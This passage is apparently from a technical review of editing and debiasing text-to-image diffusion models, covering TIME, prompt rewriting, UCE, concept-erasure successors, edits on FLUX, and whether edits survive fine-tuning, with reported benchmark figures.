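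Gu and colleagues still recommend TIME as a fast, cheap option for preferences such as colour.

### Rewriting the prompt

Memory-based Prompt Editing (MPE), by Gu and colleagues, had the best scores in the retest. It changes the prompt, not the image model. MPE stores the edits in a list. When a prompt arrives, a retrieval model finds the most similar entry, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) checks whether the prompt refers to it. If so, the language model replaces the outdated part, turning "the U.S. president eating strawberries" into "Tim Cook eating strawberries". These steps repeat until the next entry retrieved doesn't apply.

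MPE automatically edits the prompt as a careful user would by hand. It can use a language model's knowledge that "the U.S. president" and "the president of the United States" are the same person, which a formula based on overlapping vectors cannot. It also handles many edits well because it keeps them separate in the list. With all of CAKE's entries loaded at once, its score fell only from 77.2 to 74.8, while ReFACT's fell from 35.2 to 20.2.

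However, MPE can make severe mistakes, as when it reduced "flag of the United States" to "Tim Cook". Its specificity on TIMED was 72.7%, below TIME's 82.0%. A more recent language model would probably make fewer such errors. MPE also adds a language-model call to every request, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert false entries into the list. MPE suits a provider who controls the whole service. Someone who releases a model for download can't rely on it, because users can run the weights without the rewriting step. A TIME edit is part of the weights, so it doesn't have this problem.

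### Balancing gender during generation

A TIME edit makes the same change for every image, so getting an even gender split requires finding a λ at which the random starting noise leads to men in about half the images and women in the rest. A method that acts during generation can instead set the gender of each image.

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, make that choice at random. To get a direction for "female", they subtract the embedding of a prompt for a doctor from that of a prompt for a female doctor, repeat this for ten professions, average the differences and scale the result to length one. They store directions like this for gender, race and combinations of the two. For each new image they pick one, multiply it by 1.25 and add it to CLIP's single-vector summary of the prompt. Because this happens before the text enters the image network, the method also works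 on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose newer designs are not suited to TIME's edit.

They tested four professions not used to compute the directions, with 100 images each. They measured gender balance by entropy, which is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. On FLUX.1-dev, the gender directions raised entropy from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics and from 0 to 0.95 for nurses. They also asked three image-recognition models whether the person was a mechanic, and the average probability of "yes" fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The method did worse for flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where entropy reached 0.39, a split of about 92 to 8.

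The added direction applies to the whole scene, so "a team of doctors" might produce all women in one picture and all men in the next. The method also can't reliably give different genders to two people in the same image. A provider would need to exempt prompts that already state a gender.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the embeddings separately for each image. Its method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), first generates a quick preview for each random seed. TES uses CLIP to rank the previews by apparent gender, then assigns half to become men and half women. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare it with the assigned gender and the original prompt, and adjusts the embeddings by gradient descent.

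One test compared TES directly with TIME on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 100 images for each of six professions. Bias-O measures how unevenly the genders appear, and lower scores are better. The unedited model scored 0.73, TIME 0.65 and TES 0.09. UCE, a later closed-form method, scored 0.78, which is worse than no edit. For race, the scores were 0.54 for the unedited model, 0.39 for TIME and 0.14 for TES.

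The unedited scores for version 1.5 are identical to those the paper reports for version 2.1 with a different prompt, so one set is probably a copying error. This makes the exact improvement uncertain, but the gap between TIME and TES doesn't depend on the unedited scores.

Balancing the images with TES increased the time per image from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and peak memory from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes. A TIME edit adds no time per image. TES also needs a batch to rank the previews, so a service that receives requests one at a time would need another way to assign genders.

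A fixed change to the embeddings is faster, but its results are closer to TIME's than to TES's. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write male and female versions of a prompt, and takes the difference between their embeddings as the gender direction. A formula then determines how much of the original embedding's component in that direction to keep. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the paper's measure of gender imbalance fell from 47.9 to 39.7 across 34 occupations, which converts to a fall in the bias score Δ from about 0.68 to 0.56.

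Keeping part of the gender component helps the model follow prompts that specify a gender. In the sample that people checked, Lian and colleagues' method produced the requested gender in 74.6% of images, compared with 75.4% for the unedited model and 53.4% when an older projection method removed the gender information. But Lian and colleagues' method reduced the CLIP score from 32.8 to 24.2. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *FairImagen* that removing group information can also make figures look overly neutral, such as a man with feminine features. They counter this by adding back a random amount of the group direction.

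### Text edits in models that both write and draw

Unified multimodal models use a shared network to answer questions and to guide image generation. Editing such a model to say that apples are blue might therefore also make it draw blue apples. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* with UNIKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits to attributes and to facts such as a person's occupation. They applied MEMIT and two related methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, to the language layers of three unified models. They requested images with prompts that did not reveal the edited answer, and a vision-language model checked the results.

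Most of the edits did not carry over from text to images. The best image result came from using PMET to edit BLIP3o-4B. The edited model gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time but showed it in only 18.5% of images. The text test was lenient because it checked only the first token of the answer.

Gao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the connection between the language layers and the image generator. In Ovis-U1, another of the models, a fixed layer there compresses the text vectors and appears to filter out much of the edit. Having the edited model write down the relevant fact first, then adding that text to the image prompt, raised Ovis-U1's success with PMET from 9.7% to 28.3%. The same step helped BLIP3o-4B by less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues call for editing methods that act directly on the pathway to the image. TIME does this in Stable Diffusion 1.4,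 but they did not test an equivalent for unified models.

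## Later closed-form methods for many edits and for concept erasure

TIME works least well when a provider makes many edits at once, because the combined edits affect unrelated prompts. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, keeps TIME's approach but lets the user name concepts that should not change. Orgad and Belinkov worked on both methods.

### Adding a preservation set

The user gives UCE a set E of concepts to edit and a preservation set P. UCE then chooses the matrix W′ that minimises

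Σ_E ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

The first sum is the same as TIME's. The second penalises any change in the output for a protected concept, where TIME penalises any change in the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P Wcⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

TIME is the special case of this formula in which P contains only the basis vectors eⱼ (1 in one position and 0 everywhere else), each with weight λ. The sum over P then becomes λW in the first bracket and λ Σ eⱼeⱼᵀ = λI in the second. This gives TIME's solution, which protects every basis direction equally instead of protecting particular concepts.

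Gandikota and colleagues still include those basis vectors in P, because a short list of concepts alone would leave the matrix in the second bracket without an inverse, as happens to TIME at λ = 0. UCE also uses fewer embeddings per edit than TIME, because it matches only the last token of each concept.

The two-dimensional example shows the drawback of protection when the neighbour (0.6, 0.8) is added to the preservation set. The source (1, 0) should still map to (0.8, 0.6). The table compares TIME with two versions of UCE, one with the uniform penalty and one without it.

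| Input | Unedited | TIME, λ = 0.1 | UCE, λ = 0.1 | UCE, no uniform penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.818, 0.545) | (0.826, 0.522) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Neighbour (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.491, 1.127) | (0.586, 0.842) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Orthogonal vector (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.113, 0.661) | (0.15, 0.55) |

In the last column, the source reaches its target and the neighbour does not move, but the unprotected vector (0, 1), which TIME left unchanged, moves to (0.15, 0.55). This is unavoidable because (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the neighbour minus 0.75 times the source, so the outputs for those two determine its output. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, which leaves far more room to edit some vectors without moving others, so this side effect appears mainly as edits accumulate.

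### Erasure, moderation and debiasing

The same formula can make different kinds of edits, depending on the target vᵢ*. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues set the target to the output for a general word such as "art". To moderate a concept such as nudity, they set it to the output for an empty prompt.

For debiasing, the target is the concept's own output plus adjustable amounts of each attribute:

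vᵢ* = W(cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₚaₚ)

For a doctor, a₁ and a₂ could be the embeddings of "male" and "female". To find the α values, UCE repeatedly generates images, uses CLIP to count the attributes, adjusts each α in proportion to the remaining imbalance, and edits the model again. When a profession comes within five percentage points of the desired split, UCE moves it from E to P so that later edits to other professions don't undo the correction.

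This procedure can handle more than two attributes, and Gandikota and colleagues also applied it to race. They judged those results only by eye because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable. They warn that correcting one attribute can worsen another. For example, 96% of the images for "a native american person" showed men, so adding more Native American figures could also add more men.

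### How well UCE works

On 35 professions in Stable Diffusion, the average bias score Δ was 0.67 without editing, 0.44 with TIME, 0.31 with TIME plus a preservation set, and 0.22 with UCE. The preservation set therefore accounts for more than half of UCE's improvement over TIME, and UCE's search for α accounts for the rest. With 250 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.05 by chance.

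UCE improved the score for construction workers from 1.00 to 0.06 but worsened the score for counsellors from 0.06 to 0.40. Kim and colleagues found no gain from UCE in their comparison.

UCE did better at erasing objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time and without a preservation set. An image classifier's average accuracy was 78.2% before erasure. Afterwards, it was 2.6% on the erased object and 79.8% on the other nine. With ESD-u, which fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention, the figures were 12.6% and 63.2%.

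The UCE paper tested the method's limit on 1,000 artists, erasing some and protecting the rest. FID was 14.5 for the unedited model, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500. The CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 21.1 over the same range. Going from 100 to 500 erasures also meant protecting 400 fewer artists, so both changes may have contributed to the drop in quality. In a separate test with ten erasures, UCE needed at least 500 protected artists to leave the styles of other artists nearly unchanged.

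### Making the protection exact

UCE protects concepts through only one part of the sum it minimises, so the best overall solution can still change a protected concept. In the table, when UCE includes the uniform penalty, the neighbour moves 8% as far as the source, compared with 60% under TIME. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that this shift grows with the overlap between the protected and edited concepts, measured after a rescaling that depends on both lists.

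They fix this by making protection a strict condition. They write the new matrix as W + D and require Dcⱼ = 0 for every protected embedding. They find the null space, which is the set of directions at right angles to all the protected embeddings, and make D act only on the part of an embedding that lies in it. The last column of the table shows the result for the two-dimensional example.

An optional earlier step chooses a better target. UCE would replace "cassette player" with one neutral concept, but Zhang and colleagues can combine several safe concepts to get as close as possible to "cassette player". A closer target requires a smaller change to the weights. Both steps have formulas, and the whole edit takes a few seconds.

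They repeated the ten-object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, treating near-synonyms such as "cassette player" and "tape player" as the same object. After erasure with UCE, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 7.8% of images on average, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 6.7 percentage points. With double projections, the figures were 0.8% and 2.4 points. Most of UCE's remaining accuracy came from golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 56% of images, compared with 0.8% in Gandikota and colleagues' test. UCE's success on a given object therefore depends heavily on the setup.

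Preservation still isn't perfect, because the guarantee covers only the exact embeddings on the list. The text encoder gives the word "church" a different embedding when its position or the surrounding words change. A long list can also make editing impossible, because no null space is left if the protected embeddings span all 768 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only closely related concepts, or ignoring the directions in which the protected embeddings vary least, which makes the protection approximate again.

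*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already used the null space for large numbers of edits. It also added a cross projection, because traces of an erased concept could still mix with normal text during attention. This projection removes any component along the values of normal text from the targets for the new key matrix, and any component along the keys of normal text from the targets for the new value matrix.

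After 1,000 erasures, ACE's CLIP score on ordinary captions was 29.2, compared with 31.4 for the unedited model and 22.1 for UCE. ACE and UCE both reduced the share of images with nudity from 14% to 2%. ACE's FID was 47.4, which is better than UCE's 69.2 but more than three times the unedited model's 14.4. The subtitle's claim of editing "without Performance Degradation" is therefore too strong.

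RECE, another successor, repeats UCE's edit to remove traces that the first pass missed. In a test by Wang and colleagues, it reduced nudity to 1%, with image quality about the same as UCE's. Low scores don't prove that a concept is gone, since people can sometimes recover it after erasure. Liu and Zhang (2026) raise this concern in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, which changes the value vectors during generation and leaves the weights alone. CARE uses a small set of concepts to keep to identify which part of the unwanted concept's value is distinctive, then subtracts mainly that part. This matters for a cartoon character, whose value vector also carries features common to other cartoons. When CARE erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changed images of Mickey Mouse less than did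 AdaVD, an earlier method that subtracts the whole concept. But it was weaker than AdaVD at erasing Mickey Mouse when several characters were being erased. Like prompt rewriting, CARE suits a hosted service better than a downloadable model.

### Larger models

Stable Diffusion XL has about 340 million key and value parameters, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, found that UCE barely worked on the larger model. After an edit to erase Van Gogh's style, CLIP still detected the style in 86% of images, down from 100%, and making the edit stronger didn't help. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, instead found that UCE often made this model produce chaotic, noisy images.

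Novello and Tonello argue that UCE spreads tiny changes across very large matrices, and that a few larger changes would work better. Their method, SPACE, adds one term to UCE's loss:

UCE loss + μ Σ |w′|

The sum runs over every entry w′ of the new matrix, and μ sets the sum's weight in the loss. Absolute values have a sharp corner at zero, so this loss has no one-step solution. SPACE instead repeats two steps up to 1,000 times. The first lowers the UCE loss. The second moves every entry toward zero by a fixed amount, or to exactly zero if the entry is already closer than that. The whole process takes less than two minutes. Between 80% and 90% of the entries become zero, which cuts the storage for the edited matrices from 630 to about 190 megabytes.

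SPACE lowered CLIP's recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%. It also reduced the number of images with nudity in a standard test from 61 to 16, while UCE left 37. But recognition of Picasso's style fell from 100% to 58%, a larger drop than for Van Gogh, the artist SPACE was supposed to erase. The new term may be partly responsible, because it pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their original values, and removing most of a matrix's entries can affect any concept. The Picasso result is hard to reconcile with Novello and Tonello's claim that SPACE offers the best balance between erasure and preservation.

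### Generators without separate cross-attention

Closed-form edits can work on some newer generators, but in different layers. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, which mixes the text and image vectors. *GEM* (2026), a study of erasure in such models, follows the UCE team's advice for FLUX and edits the layers that bring text into the network. The text vectors there have not yet mixed with the image, so they still depend only on the prompt, as TIME's approach requires.

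Zhang and colleagues also edited FLUX at these embedding layers. The unedited model's accuracy averaged 90.6% across the ten objects. Erasing an object lowered its average accuracy to 23.9% with UCE and 1.0% with double projections. Accuracy on the other objects fell by only 2.2 points with UCE and 0.6 points with double projections. UCE erased five of the ten objects completely but left accuracy at 63% for churches, 73% for petrol pumps and 76% for golf balls.

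*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well UCE erases celebrities from FLUX.1. A face-recognition program identified the celebrity in 61% of images before the edit and 12% after it. The paper's own method, which shifts the text vectors inside the network during generation, reduced this to 1%. The two methods' results were much closer for artistic styles.

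*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) overstates UCE's generality by calling it architecture-agnostic. The *GEM* study could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 because that model combines the outputs of two kinds of text encoder, CLIP and T5, before the layer that UCE would edit. The FLUX tests also involved only removal, so they are weaker evidence for TIME's original task of changing a default.

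Some transformer-based generators still have separate cross-attention layers. Of the two video models Liu and Zhang worked with, Wan2.1 has them, while CogVideoX uses joint attention. On Wan2.1, UCE was less effective than their own generation-time method at removing actions such as kicking, so having the layers that UCE edits doesn't guarantee a strong result.

### After fine-tuning

Providers often fine-tune a model after editing it, for example to give it a new visual style. He, Liu and colleagues tested whether UCE edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 survive fine-tuning. They made one edit to balance gender and another to remove unsafe content, then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, usually a set of 1,220 anime-style images. They compared full fine-tuning with DreamBooth and two other light methods, LoRA and DoRA, which they applied only to the text encoder.

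The table gives the average Δ for six professions and how many of 50 images people judged unsafe. The columns without UCE show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

| Fine-tuning | Δ without UCE | Δ with UCE | Unsafe without UCE | Unsafe with UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 10 | 2 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 8 | 8 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 14 | 11 |
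| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6 | 5 |

Gender balance weakened somewhat after full fine-tuning and DreamBooth. With full fine-tuning, Δ rose from 0.50 to 0.70 for CEOs and from 0.52 to 0.72 for farmers. The average did not change with DoRA and improved with LoRA. He, Liu and colleagues say that all four methods weakened the edit, because they measured the size of each change but not its direction. They also generated only 30 images per profession, so chance could explain a rise in the average from 0.55 to 0.61. In every case, the edited model remained better balanced than one fine-tuned without the edit.

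The safety edit was less durable. After full fine-tuning, the edited model produced as many unsafe images as the model without the edit, and after LoRA and DoRA it did only slightly better. On FLUX, UCE reduced unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50, but fine-tuning raised the number to 7. He, Liu and colleagues advise providers to reapply such edits after fine-tuning, which is practical with UCE because an edit takes less than a minute.
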